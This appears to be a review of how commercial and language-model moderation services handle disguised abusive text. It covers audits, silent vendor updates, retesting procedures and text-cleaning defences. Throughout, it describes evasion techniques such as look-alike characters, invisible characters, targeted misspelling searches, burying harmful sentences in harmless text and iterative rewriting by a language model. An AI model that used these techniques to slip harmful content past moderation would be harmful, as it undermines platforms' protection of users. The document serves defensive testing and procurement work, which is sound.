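Comparisons within a language are more reliable than comparisons across languages. Baidu's service caught more of the unaltered Chinese abuse than Huawei's, and its error rate was lower for every change in the table except spaces, where both had 0%. In English, Perspective did better than the open BERT model in every row, although the two were nearly equal on swapped letters. The BERT model caught only 659 of the 1,633 unaltered messages.

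Even in one language, a service can have different weak points for different kinds of content. Adding spaces fooled Perspective 8.3% of the time on pornographic messages, compared with 68.2% on abusive ones. Look-alike characters had the opposite pattern, fooling it 36.9% of the time on pornography and 19.4% on abuse. Wang and colleagues don't explain this reversal. The pornography figures come from 168 messages, because Perspective had missed the other 369 before any changes.

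Most malicious advertisements got past both Baidu's and Huawei's services without any altered spelling. Baidu's service caught 280 of 1,000 unaltered advertisements and Huawei's caught 288, so a company relying on either to block scams would have missed about 70% of them.

### Random and targeted spellings on Perspective

Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments, using ANTHRO's collection of spellings found in people's real writing. They report the service's "precision", which normally means the share of flagged texts that are toxic. That would always be 1 in a test with only toxic texts, so they seem to mean the share that Perspective caught.

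| Change | Share caught | Comments caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 190 |
| 25% of words altered at random | 0.90 | 180 |
| 50% of words altered at random | 0.82 | 164 |
| Targeted search | 0.12 | 24 |

Random changes hid at most 26 of the 190 comments that Perspective had caught, while the targeted search hid 166 of them, or 87%.

Altering a quarter of a comment's words at random leaves a single insult intact three times out of four. When the program alters the insult, it picks one spelling at random, which Perspective may still recognise. Doubling the share of altered words more than doubled the loss, from 5 points to 13. One likely reason is that some comments contain two insults and escape detection only if both are altered.

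Like TextBugger, the targeted search starts with the most influential word and keeps the most damaging spelling. It also had more spellings to choose from, because this version of the attack combined TextBugger's edits with the human-written ones.

The 87% is well above TextBugger's 60.1% in 2018, but this doesn't mean Perspective had become weaker. The texts differed, and Le and colleagues' procedure has no similarity limit, so it could alter as many words as necessary and may have made some texts hard to read. Jigsaw had also rebuilt Perspective's model by 2022, and neither ANTHRO nor MTTM identifies the version tested.

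Le and colleagues later tested Perspective with CrypText, which also alters random words. Perspective's accuracy fell by nearly 10% when they altered 25% of the text, about twice the drop in the ANTHRO test. The drop may be larger because CrypText's default settings allow spellings up to three character edits from the original, whereas the ANTHRO attack allowed only one. The two tests may also have used different comments.

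### The audit of five moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues ran the largest comparison of commercial services, sending them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator on four collections of English texts. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. ToxiGen and SBIC contain more implicit hate, which belittles a group without using slurs.

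The next table uses AUC to show how well each service separated hateful texts from harmless ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on any threshold, and guessing would give 50%.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 97.4% | 75.1% | 79.2% | 72.7% |
| OpenAI | 86.9% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
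| Perspective | 97.2% | 70.2% | 82.9% | 73.9% |
| Microsoft | 81.7% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Google | 67.4% | 52.2% | 65.0% | 66.2% |

Hartmann and colleagues judge Amazon's and OpenAI's services the most consistent overall. OpenAI's had the highest AUC on every dataset except Civil Comments, and its AUC varied the least, from 81.1% to 87.3%. Amazon's and Perspective's services scored far higher on Civil Comments than on the other datasets. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published Civil Comments, so Perspective's result there may partly reflect training on that dataset. Amazon may also have trained its model on this public dataset, but it doesn't disclose its training data.

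The term "linguistic variations" in the audit's title covers implicit hate, dialect, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, but not misspellings. One experiment changed the wording of texts, but only by replacing the names of groups. For example, "Being Christian is fun" had an average toxicity score of 0.36 across the services, while "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind.

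The researchers also examined why the services had missed a sample of 1,086 texts. For each text, they estimated how much every word had raised or lowered the score, and then two of them assigned a likely cause. Implicit hate accounted for 19–28% of the misses, depending on the service, and spelling variations for only 0–3%.

From this, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that spelling seems to be less of a challenge for these services. But the share of misses due to misspelling depends on how many texts were misspelt, and a language model wrote much of ToxiGen, presumably with few errors. Suppose 2% of the hateful texts were misspelt, and a service missed all of those and half of the hateful texts overall. Misspelt texts would then make up only 4% of its misses. The audit is therefore good evidence of how well the services recognise abusive meaning, but very weak evidence of how well they handle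 misspelling.

### Thresholds and false alarms

AUC measures how well a service can separate toxic from non-toxic texts, but the customer's results also depend on the threshold, as the audit's figures for Civil Comments illustrate. The last two columns apply the audit's error rates to a hypothetical site with 10,000 comments, 500 of them toxic.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Toxic comments caught, out of 500 | Harmless comments flagged, out of 9,500 |
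|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 460 | 713 |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 396 | 314 |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 372 | 1,625 |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 360 | 1,938 |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 491 | 5,548 |

Perspective missed more than twice as many toxic comments as Amazon's service, although their AUCs were almost the same. Most of that difference comes from the threshold for flagging a comment. A customer could have lowered Perspective's threshold to catch more abuse, but this would also have caused more false alarms. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts but flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones, so there was plenty of room to lower the threshold.

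Google's service caught the most toxic comments because it flagged more than half of all comments. For the same reason, it would also score well on a test of misspellings that used only toxic texts.

Some of Google's false alarms may come from how the researchers combined its categories. They chose the categories that best matched each collection and used the highest score among them. The audit's list for Google includes "religion and belief", "politics" and "health". If "religion and belief" counted, a harmless sentence about Judaism could be flagged as hate speech just for mentioning religion. On ToxiGen, the service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues say the problem persisted across several configurations, but anyone testing the service should still look at its toxicity categories separately.

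All five services tended to flag harmless texts for mentioning certain groups. Among the false alarms examined, neutral sentences containing a group's name made up 27% of Microsoft's and 6% of Perspective's. Counter-speech made up 6–9% of each service's. Tests that alter spelling usually leave out such harmless texts, even though a customer who lowers the threshold to catch more disguised insults will also flag more of these texts.

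The researchers judged that 7–12% of the texts counted as missed hate speech were not hateful, so some of the original labels may be wrong. OpenAI's figures on ToxiGen also contain an error, because the reported accuracy is 70.3% but the two error rates imply about 81%.

In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective gave customers real guidance on choosing a threshold. OpenAI advised customers to choose one carefully but did not explain how, and Google told them not to rely on its scores for accuracy. The audit recommends that vendors suggest thresholds for particular uses and say where their models tend to fail.

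### What a buyer can infer from a ranking

The service that ranks first on one collection of texts may not rank first on another. On Civil Comments, Perspective had an F1 of 87.7% and OpenAI's service had 78.6%. But *Optimus* (2025), which tested both on other toxic texts, reports an average F1 of 74.5% for OpenAI's service and 70% for Perspective. A ranking is more useful to a buyer if it is based on texts like those the service will handle.

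The results of a comparison also depend on how the researchers chose the texts. For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 sentences to expose Perspective's weaknesses, testing many of them on the service as they wrote. Perspective's F1 on this set was 0.08, compared with 0.61 for GPT-3, an early large language model given a few labelled examples. On 1,000 tweets from an independent collection, Perspective scored 0.48 and GPT-3 scored 0.52. The first test is useful for finding faults in Perspective, but it greatly exaggerates the gap between the two systems.

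Google's service had the lowest AUC on all four collections in the audit, and Microsoft's had the second lowest on all four, while the order of the other three services varied. A low rank can be more informative when it recurs, so a buyer considering a service that repeatedly ranks last should want to see good results on their own site's comments before choosing it.

Error rates for each type of change are more useful than an overall score, because buyers can weight them by how often each change appears on their own site. For example, two English-language services might have the same error rates as Perspective and Huawei's service in the MTTM test. If 80% of disguised insults used look-alikes and 20% used spaces, the first service would miss about 29% of them and the second about 61%. If the proportions were reversed, the first would miss 58% and the second 15%.

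Buyers also need to check that a ranked product is still for sale. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses the closure of Perspective, which will not be available after December 2026. The audit tested Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, but *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Azure AI Content Safety as Microsoft's moderation service. OpenAI's current date-stamped model is from September 2024, a month after the audit ended.

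More recent studies give little reason to expect that newer services resist deliberate disguise. *HateBench* (2025) found eight hate-speech detectors vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and a follow-up, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), still treats their performance on adversarial hate speech as an open question. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, report that thirteen moderation systems, including commercial ones, caught fewer than 1% of altered texts, although people could usually still recognise the harmful content. When every system fails that badly, a buyer can't use a ranking to find one that will stop a determined attacker, but a ranking may still help them find one that handles ordinary misspellings and raises fewer false alarms.

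## Repeating the test after an update or a switch to a language model

A test result describes the model in use on the day of the test. A vendor can later replace that model without changing the service's address or response format, so the customer's software keeps working. The old error rates may then be too high or too low, and the customer may not know to test again.

### How much a silent update can change

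Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of Perspective's updates on scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text fragments used to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. Perspective had first scored the fragments before September 2020. When the team rescored them in February 2023, the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. (The paper reports the drop in fragments above 0.5 as 49%, but these counts give 46%.)

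The updates also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models partly by Perspective's toxicity scores for their output, but its team had scored the models at different times. When the benchmark was only about six months old, the team rescored the saved output, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

If a new model gives generally lower scores, a misspelled insult that scored 0.55 with the old model might score 0.45 with the new one, even if the new model recognises misspellings just as well. At a threshold of 0.5, a tester who had saved only the labels would wrongly conclude that the service had become easier to fool.

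According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting customers stay on a fixed version. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* used Perspective in 2026 and couldn't tell whether its model had changed since the original HateBench experiments. The paper could compare two named versions of OpenAI's moderation model, and found the newer one slightly more robust to adversarial hate speech, though the attacks weren't limited to spelling.

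### Perspective's record on misspelling and negation

Published tests of Perspective span nine years, but few repeat an earlier test. They also measure different things, and a model can improve on misspelled words without improving on negation.

The 2017 edits by Hosseini and colleagues lost most of their effect within a year, which is the clearest sign of progress on misspelling. Jigsaw rebuilt the model in 2022, and in its own tests the new model beat every model it was compared with on disguised spellings, according to Piedras and colleagues. In the 2022 test with human-written spellings, a targeted search still hid most toxic comments from the classifier, though that test may have used the older model.

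Two other audits, from 2020 and 2023, are mainly about meaning. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists Perspective scores from August 2017 of 0.20 for "I am a man" and 0.87 for "I am a gay black woman". By 2020, Perspective did better on those sentences but still gave high scores to many harmless tweets. It gave 0.91 to a tweet by someone swearing at the sight of a spider web, and 0.84 to one that praised a person's talent with a swear word shortened to "FCKN", so the model had probably learned that common respelling. Piedras and colleagues found the same confusion between swearing and abuse in 2023, when Perspective rated all 18 of their harmless sentences with swear words as toxic.

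Perspective's handling of negation seems to have improved much less, if at all. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) retried the first of the negated phrases from 2017, which ends "you are not an idiot", and its toxicity score rose from 73% to 80%. They also put "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments from a Jigsaw collection, divided into two sets. Perspective scored only about one comment in each set below 0.5, an accuracy of 0.3%.

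That figure exaggerates the problem. The program chose which words to negate partly by their effect on Perspective's score, and it sometimes left other insults in the comment unchanged. A high score for such a comment is correct, but the study counted it as an error. The paper appeared in February 2026 and gives no test date. Its web references date from April 2022, so the results may come from a much older model.

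Alexiou and Mertoguno's remedy works outside the model. A program scores the negated part of a sentence separately and, if the score is above 0.5, subtracts it from 1. "Not an idiot" scored 0.93 on its own, so it counts as 0.07. It then averages the scores for all parts of the sentence, weighted by length. This raised accuracy to 82% on one set and 87% on the other. But Alexiou and Mertoguno treated every comment in both sets as harmless, so their results can't show how often the rule would mark a real insult as harmless, such as "Why not admit you're an idiot?"

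### What ends with Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw isn't offering direct help with moving to another service.

Customers who switch will need a new threshold. While Perspective still works, a site can score a few thousand of its own comments with both services and choose the threshold that gives the new service the same false-alarm rate as Perspective. After Perspective closes, the site can do this only with comments whose Perspective scores it has saved.

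The loss to research is larger. *Bye Bye Perspective API* counts 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 evaluated it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. Silent updates had already made results from different years hard to compare. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun the texts to check those results, including every attack on Perspective described so far.

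The paper preserves some of the record by releasing Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with these scores, but they can't use them to find out how Perspective would have scored a misspelling that was never submitted to it. Anyone with a collection of altered texts should therefore score it with Perspective before the end of December and save the date and settings with the results.

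### A test that can be repeated

A useful re-test has to separate changes in how the service handles misspelling from other changes in the model. The following procedure does this with a fairly small number of queries:

1. Save a fixed set of seed texts, both toxic and harmless, with their altered versions. Use a file format that preserves the exact character codes, because some programs correct spelling or replace unusual characters automatically.
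2. Record the date, the model version if the service gives one, the language, the categories, the threshold and the full response. For a language model, also save the prompt and the sampling settings.
3. Send the unaltered seed texts in every round as controls. Include a few long, harmless comments with an obvious insult at the end.
4. Send some of the texts several times on the same day to measure random variation.
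5. In each later round, send the fixed set again, plus a fresh set made by the same rules from new seed texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend using control texts for public benchmarks and rescoring everything whenever the control scores change. A site could send 100 control texts every month and run the whole test only if their scores change or the vendor announces an update. The long comments in step 3 test whether the service scores the whole text. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that *Bye Bye Perspective API* says was missing from the service's documentation. Any edit beyond that point would have had no effect on the score, which could make the service look robust.

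Repeated queries help show how large a change must be to stand out from random variation. If 4% of texts get a different label when the tester sends them twice on the same day, a two-point change between months could easily be noise. A conventional classifier will usually return the same score each time, so repeating queries matters most for language models.

The fresh set helps show whether a vendor has fixed only the examples it has seen. Suppose a service misses half of the altered insults in the first round. After an update, it misses 10% of the same texts but 45% of the fresh ones. The vendor has probably trained on the old texts, or on the spellings in them, without making the model much better at reading misspellings in general. The tester should also run both sets through an open model saved on their own computer. That model can't change, so if it does equally well on both sets, the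 fresh texts are probably no harder than the old ones.

A language model can write the new texts. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) used GPT-4o to alter 50 sensitive phrases with added punctuation, spaces, masking and other changes for a test of AutoMod, the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch. A person should still check that each text contains the intended change.

If the vendor offers versions labeled by date, as OpenAI does for its moderation model, a customer can stay on one version and test the next before switching.

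### How well language models read misspellings

A site can also moderate comments with a general language model, by sending it each comment with an instruction such as "Does this comment contain abuse? Answer yes or no." These models can often work out the intended word from a misspelling, so they might do better than a small classifier.

The most direct comparison supports this only roughly. Yang and colleagues applied DeepWordBug and TextBugger to short harmful sentences and sent the altered sentences to thirteen moderation systems. The table shows six of these systems, including the general language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

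| System | Missed before edits (estimate) | Missed after DeepWordBug | Missed after TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend, toxicity | 11% | 17.3% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 12% | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| Perspective | 28% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| Microsoft Content Safety | 23% | 32.9% | 32.9% |

The two language models caught more than 90% of the edited sentences. Much of their lead comes from catching more of the sentences before they were edited. The paper calls the last two columns "evasion rates", but they include texts that the system would have missed even without the edits.

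The estimates in the first column combine the paper's results for five kinds of harmful content, each weighted by the number of texts its percentages imply. The paper doesn't report these estimates, and they may not cover exactly the same sentences as the other columns. For one open model, the same calculation gives 46% before the edits and 38% after. A gap of a few points therefore can't be attributed to spelling.

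The attacks may also have been weak. Both gave almost the same result on every system, and Perspective missed only about a third of the edited sentences. In 2018, TextBugger alone hid 60% of the toxic comments that Perspective had caught before they were edited. A longer search might find many more misspellings that make GPT-4o misclassify a sentence. The results are evidence that language models can handle a limited set of misspellings, but weaker evidence that they can withstand a determined attacker.

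Other recent tests used changes that were not chosen for their effect on the model. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested a detector for harmful chat on 500 texts. When the researchers replaced characters with others that sounded or looked similar, the detector's F1 rose by 0.011, which could easily be chance. Writing half of the main words in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, lowered F1 by 0.001.

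Small classifiers can also handle a fair amount of random noise. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) compared two classifiers based on RoBERTa, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. After random insertions at a rate of 15%, both classifiers still had F1 scores above 80% (81% and 86%). The texts and labels differ from those in the other studies, so these figures don't show which type of model is more robust. They suggest that a site worried only about ordinary typos may not need a large language model.

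### Disguises that go beyond spelling

GPT-4o lost nearly all of its advantage against Yang and colleagues' main attack, which hid harmful sentences inside longer, harmless reviews and used the text's layout and appearance to make the hidden words stand out to a reader. After a single attempt, GPT-4o caught only 2–4% of the messages, depending on the kind of harm, and Microsoft's service caught 12–17%. The figure of less than 1% in the paper's summary is based on up to three attempts by the attacker.

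Most people could still read the messages. In the second part of the study, 250 people recognised about 80% of them on average. However, they knew they were looking for harmful content and might have noticed less while scrolling through a website.

Results from this attack are weak evidence about how a classifier handles misspellings, because the harmful words can keep their normal spelling. Surrounding them with harmless text hid about 70% of the messages from Perspective, even without visual emphasis. A classifier that receives only plain text also doesn't get most of the formatting that helps a reader pick out the message.

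In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied real users' disguises in 5,002 harmful texts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The texts covered abuse, pornography, fraud, spam and unwanted advertising. All had got past the platform's moderation before a user reported them, so they were harder to catch than typical harmful posts. Some writers split characters, inserted symbols or replaced characters with others that sound the same. Others used coded expressions, which can be spelt correctly.

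Seven large language models missed 38.4% of these texts on average, from 31.7% for GPT-5.5 to 43.3% for GLM 5.1. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the texts over twelve rounds, improving its approach based on the moderator's responses. The average miss rate rose to 80.3%, counting only rewrites that still seemed to convey the harmful meaning.

The increase came from rewriting, which could change the wording as well as the characters. Even the original 38.4% combines misspellings with coded language, so neither figure measures how often a character-level change would fool these models. The moderators' instructions may also have affected the results. The prompt for advertising included an instruction to let a text through if the evidence was insufficient.

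Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate depended heavily on which model rewrote the texts. It was 73.0% with the rewriting model used in the main test, 39.9% with a different one, and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which usually refused to help or produced a harmless text. A site that repeats such a test should therefore use the same rewriting model and the same texts each time. The benchmark leaves out harmless posts, so a customer would need a separate test for false alarms.

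### Cost, delay and consistency

Language models are now cheap enough to check every comment on many sites. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports spending $15 to label its new collection of 16,524 texts with GPT-5-mini, or less than a tenth of a cent per text. At that price, checking 100,000 comments a day would cost about $90 a day. OpenAI's dedicated moderation service is free, and a small classifier can run on the site's own computers.

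Paying more for a language model doesn't necessarily improve classification of normally spelt text. On the original HateBench collection, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.865, while the best dedicated classifier had 0.864. GPT-5-mini caught about 92% of the hateful texts but wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless ones.

Delay matters most if the site checks a comment before publishing it. Perspective typically answered in about a tenth of a second. Its 2022 base model had 102 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, so a large language model may need far more computation for each comment. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering will take longer still. A site should measure the average response time and the slowest responses at its busiest times.

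Language models can also be less consistent. In the HateBench test, 29 of GPT-5-mini's answers, out of about 7,800, didn't match any of the allowed labels, so the site's software needs a rule for such cases. Changing the prompt can shift the results as much as a new model might, so it calls for a new test.

Jian and colleagues reduced random variation by setting the moderators' temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's output, to zero. When they repeated the whole attack three times on small open models, the results varied by less than one percentage point on average. The average was stable, but an individual comment could still get different labels, especially from a model that the vendor hosts and updates.

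A site can save money by having a small classifier check every comment and sending only the doubtful ones to a language model, usually those with middling scores, say between 30% and 80%. This rule can miss every disguised insult, because a successful edit can lower the small classifier's score below that range. In the 2017 test of Perspective, all nine edited phrases scored 20% or less, so the rule would have sent none of them to the language model.

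The site therefore needs a second rule for sending comments to the language model, based on signs such as unfamiliar words, punctuation inside words or a mixture of alphabets. If 10% of comments have middling scores and another 5% have odd spelling, the model would check 15,000 of the 100,000 comments, for about $14 a day instead of $90. The site should also send the model a small random sample of the remaining comments, and have people check the ones it flags, to find disguises that both rules miss.

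## Cleaning the text before it is classified

A site can undo many character-level changes before it sends a comment to the service, without access to the model. Some vendors also seem to clean text themselves. But cleaning also alters comments that nobody disguised, and the steps that repair the most misspellings tend to damage ordinary text the most.

### Seven steps applied to one sentence

Each step below repairs one word in the sentence "The ⓟlot is slоw, the ac·ting is du.ll, the jokes are wea k and the ending is sooooo terible." The "o" in "slоw" is Cyrillic, and the dot in "ac·ting" stands for an invisible character. The last column shows how a careless version of each step can damage harmless text.

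| Step | Before | After | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility normalisation | ⓟlot | plot | "10²" becomes "102" |
| Look-alike mapping | slоw | slow | Russian words acquire Latin letters |
| Removing invisible characters | ac·ting | acting | A Persian word changes its meaning |
| Stripping punctuation inside words | du.ll | dull | "we're" becomes "were" |
| Rejoining split words | wea k | weak | "not able" becomes "notable" |
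| Reducing repeated letters | sooooo | so | "goood" becomes "god" |
| Spelling correction | terible | terrible | "dum biryani", a rice dish, becomes "dumb biryani" |

Spelling correction should come last because many correctors search only for words within a few edits of the misspelling. "Sooooo" is four deletions away from "so", which may be too far, but the previous step has already shortened it.

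### Why the Cyrillic "a" survives normalisation

Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) turns decorative characters into plain ones. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), it does so only for characters that represent "the same abstract character". NFKC therefore converts a circled "p" to an ordinary "p", but it doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", which is a different letter that looks like the Latin one. It also leaves plain English letters, digits and punctuation unchanged, so it can't repair "terible" or "terr1ble".

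The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly, because it erases distinctions that sometimes matter, such as the one between superscript and ordinary digits. This is a small problem for a site that displays the original comment and uses the normalised copy only for scoring.

Look-alikes need a separate table that maps each one to a plain letter. The list in the Unicode Consortium's security standard is poorly suited to this because it is meant for comparing two strings, for example to catch an imitation of "paypal" that contains two Cyrillic letters. For a comparison, it doesn't matter what the characters become as long as similar ones become the same. The list turns both the digit "1" and the capital "I" into a lower-case "l", so "I paid 11 euros" would become "l paid ll euros".

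*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared the full list with a smaller hand-picked table on nine detectors of machine-written text. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the small table 61.8%, but the full list still failed to restore detection. Four of the nine detectors also flagged unaltered human writing as machine-written more often when the full list was used, and none did with the small table. Toxicity classifiers may react differently, but the full list would also give them garbled text such as "l paid ll euros".

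*Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating transcription software, mentions that Unicode also publishes a shorter list of characters that are often identical in typefaces. A site can start from that list or filter the full one. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo starts with about 6,565 entries and keeps only the roughly 600 that resemble a Latin letter or digit and that NFKC doesn't already handle. The two methods convert the 31 characters in the title differently, a conflict that running NFKC first avoids. The old long "ſ", for instance, becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the look-alike list.

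To avoid altering Russian comments, the site can apply the table only to words that mix alphabets. This misses words made entirely of look-alikes, such as "scope" spelled in Cyrillic letters, so a lone Cyrillic word in an otherwise English comment is worth converting too.

Digits are harder to convert back because the same digit can replace different letters, as "1" replaces "i" in "terr1ble" and "l" in "awfu1ly". The program can try both letters and keep whichever gives a dictionary word.

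Some sites also remove accents, which defeats attacks that add them to plain letters. In German, though, this changes "schön" (beautiful) to "schon" (already), which removes the praise from a review that uses the word.

### Invisible characters

Deleting invisible characters is simple and, in English, nearly harmless. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, inserting them made one detector label 98.5% of human texts as machine-written, and cleaning the text brought the rate back to 1.0%. A high published success rate for such an attack may therefore depend more on whether the researchers cleaned the text than on how good the classifier is.

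Some languages need certain invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium's security standard cites a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. Malayalam and Sinhala also use invisible characters to display certain words correctly. The standard specifies where these characters are legitimate, so a multilingual site can keep them in those places and delete them everywhere else.

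Deleting the control characters that reorder text doesn't recover the text a reader sees. If someone stores the letters of "terrible" backwards and adds control characters that display them in the right order, deleting the controls leaves "elbirret". Before deleting them, the program must work out the order in which the letters appear on screen, as the Unicode Consortium's comparison method does.

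### Punctuation, spaces and repeated letters

These three steps change ordinary characters, so they need a dictionary to limit the damage to correctly written words. A sensible rule is to strip punctuation from a word only if the original isn't in the dictionary and the stripped version is. This repairs "du.ll" and leaves "well-made" alone. Contractions, numbers and web addresses need exemptions.

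Removing the asterisk from a masked word such as "terr*ble" gives "terrble", which a spelling corrector can repair. But "d*ll" could be "dull" or "doll", and choosing between them requires the rest of the sentence.

To repair split words, the program can join two neighbouring strings if at least one of them isn't a word and the combination is. This rule would repair "wea k" but miss "forgot ten", because "forgot" and "ten" are both words. A looser rule could catch such cases, but it would also change "not able" to "notable" in "The seller was not able to help", making the complaint look more like praise. Runs of single letters, as in "t e r r i b l e", are safer to join because they are rare in ordinary text.

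Kurita and colleagues shortened runs of more than three repeated letters, which turned "stupiiiiddddd" into "stupid" but left "iidiot" unchanged. If the rule always reduces a run to one letter, as that example suggests, it would also turn "terrrrrible" into "terible". A better rule shortens the run to two letters, checks the dictionary, and tries one letter only if the two-letter spelling isn't there. That gives "good" for "goood" and "so" for "sooooo", but it also gives "loose" for "looose" even when the writer meant "lose".

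### Microsoft's spelling checker against TextBugger

Li and colleagues tested spelling correction by running text altered by TextBugger through a context-aware Microsoft spell checker. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the checker. The researchers had trained the IBM and fastText toxicity classifiers themselves.

| Service or model | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Toxic comments |
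|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70.1% → 22.2% | 86.9% → 38.2% | – |
| Microsoft | 100% → 32.2% | 96.8% → 30.8% | – |
| Amazon | 100% → 20.8% | 95.7% → 31.1% | – |
| IBM | 97.1% → 27.1% | 98.8% → 36.3% | 61.8% → 14.8% |
| fastText | 85.4% → 21.1% | 65.5% → 28.6% | 58.2% → 29.0% |
| Perspective | – | – | 60.1% → 35.6% |
| ParallelDots | – | – | 82.1% → 40.3% |
| Aylien | – | – | 68.4% → 42.7% |

In most cases, the checker stopped more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without it. It also changed how the services ranked. On long reviews, Amazon's service moved from joint last to first, just ahead of Google's.

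The checker did worst with whole-word replacements, correcting fewer than 10% of them, which explains some of the attacks that still succeeded. Added spaces were the easiest edits to correct in the long film reviews, and missing letters were the easiest in the Wikipedia comments. The checker corrected fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in the comments aimed at Perspective and Aylien, the two services that benefited least from it.

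These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Li and colleagues seem to have applied the checker only after TextBugger had finished the adversarial texts, so TextBugger could not search for edits that the checker would miss. They also give no figures for the checker's effect on unaltered texts.

### Attacks that search through the cleaning

Le and colleagues, who built ANTHRO, ran a harder test in which the attacks searched for damaging spellings with the cleaning already in place, so an edit counted only if it survived the cleaning. They added three cleaners one after another: accent removal, look-alike mapping, and NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. For each of three tasks (toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying), they attacked 200 texts and repeated this three times. The next table shows the success rates averaged over the tasks. BERT removes accents by default,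 so accent removal has a column only for RoBERTa.

| Attack | BERT alone | BERT, plus look-alikes | BERT, plus NeuSpell | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa, accents removed | RoBERTa, plus look-alikes | RoBERTa, plus NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 7% | 6% | 11% | 100% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 4% | 2% | 44% | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 81% | 69% | 79% | 79% | 81% | 64% |
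| ANTHRO | 75% | 75% | 63% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 84% |

Cleaning worked well against the two attacks that rely on unusual characters. Accent removal cut VIPER's success on RoBERTa from almost 100% to between 5% and 17%, depending on the task. Look-alike mapping had the same effect on DeepWordBug, which used look-alikes in this test. Neither cleaner did much against TextBugger or ANTHRO, because these attacks put ordinary letters in the wrong places, and a character table doesn't convert ordinary letters.

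NeuSpell reduced TextBugger's success rate by about 15 percentage points on average. On RoBERTa, it cut the rate from 93% to 57% for hate speech, but only from 74% to 68% for toxic comments. Against ANTHRO's human-written spellings, it helped on BERT but made almost no difference on RoBERTa. Capitals may explain part of the difference between the two models, because RoBERTa is case-sensitive and a corrector may leave the capitals in "democRATs" unchanged.

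An attack that combined both sets of spellings still flipped 83% of labels on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa with all three cleaners running. Le and colleagues explain that correctors such as NeuSpell are trained on common or randomly generated misspellings, while an attacker needs only one good spelling that the corrector misses.

The corrector may have helped VIPER. After Le and colleagues added NeuSpell, VIPER's success at hiding cyberbullying from BERT rose from 10% to 17%, presumably because NeuSpell changed some insults into harmless words.

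### A word recogniser that gives attackers fewer options

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built a corrector for this kind of attacker. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Terrible" and "terrilbe" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. A recurrent network then processes the whole sentence and predicts the intended words. In an example from the accompanying code, *adversarial misspellings*, it turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed".

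The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling words outside it: passing the word through unchanged, using a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replacing the word with a neutral one such as "a". They tested each on a BERT model that classifies film-review sentences. The attack tried every swap, deletion, insertion and neighbouring-key error inside words of at least four letters, except very common words, until one changed the label. For two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second.

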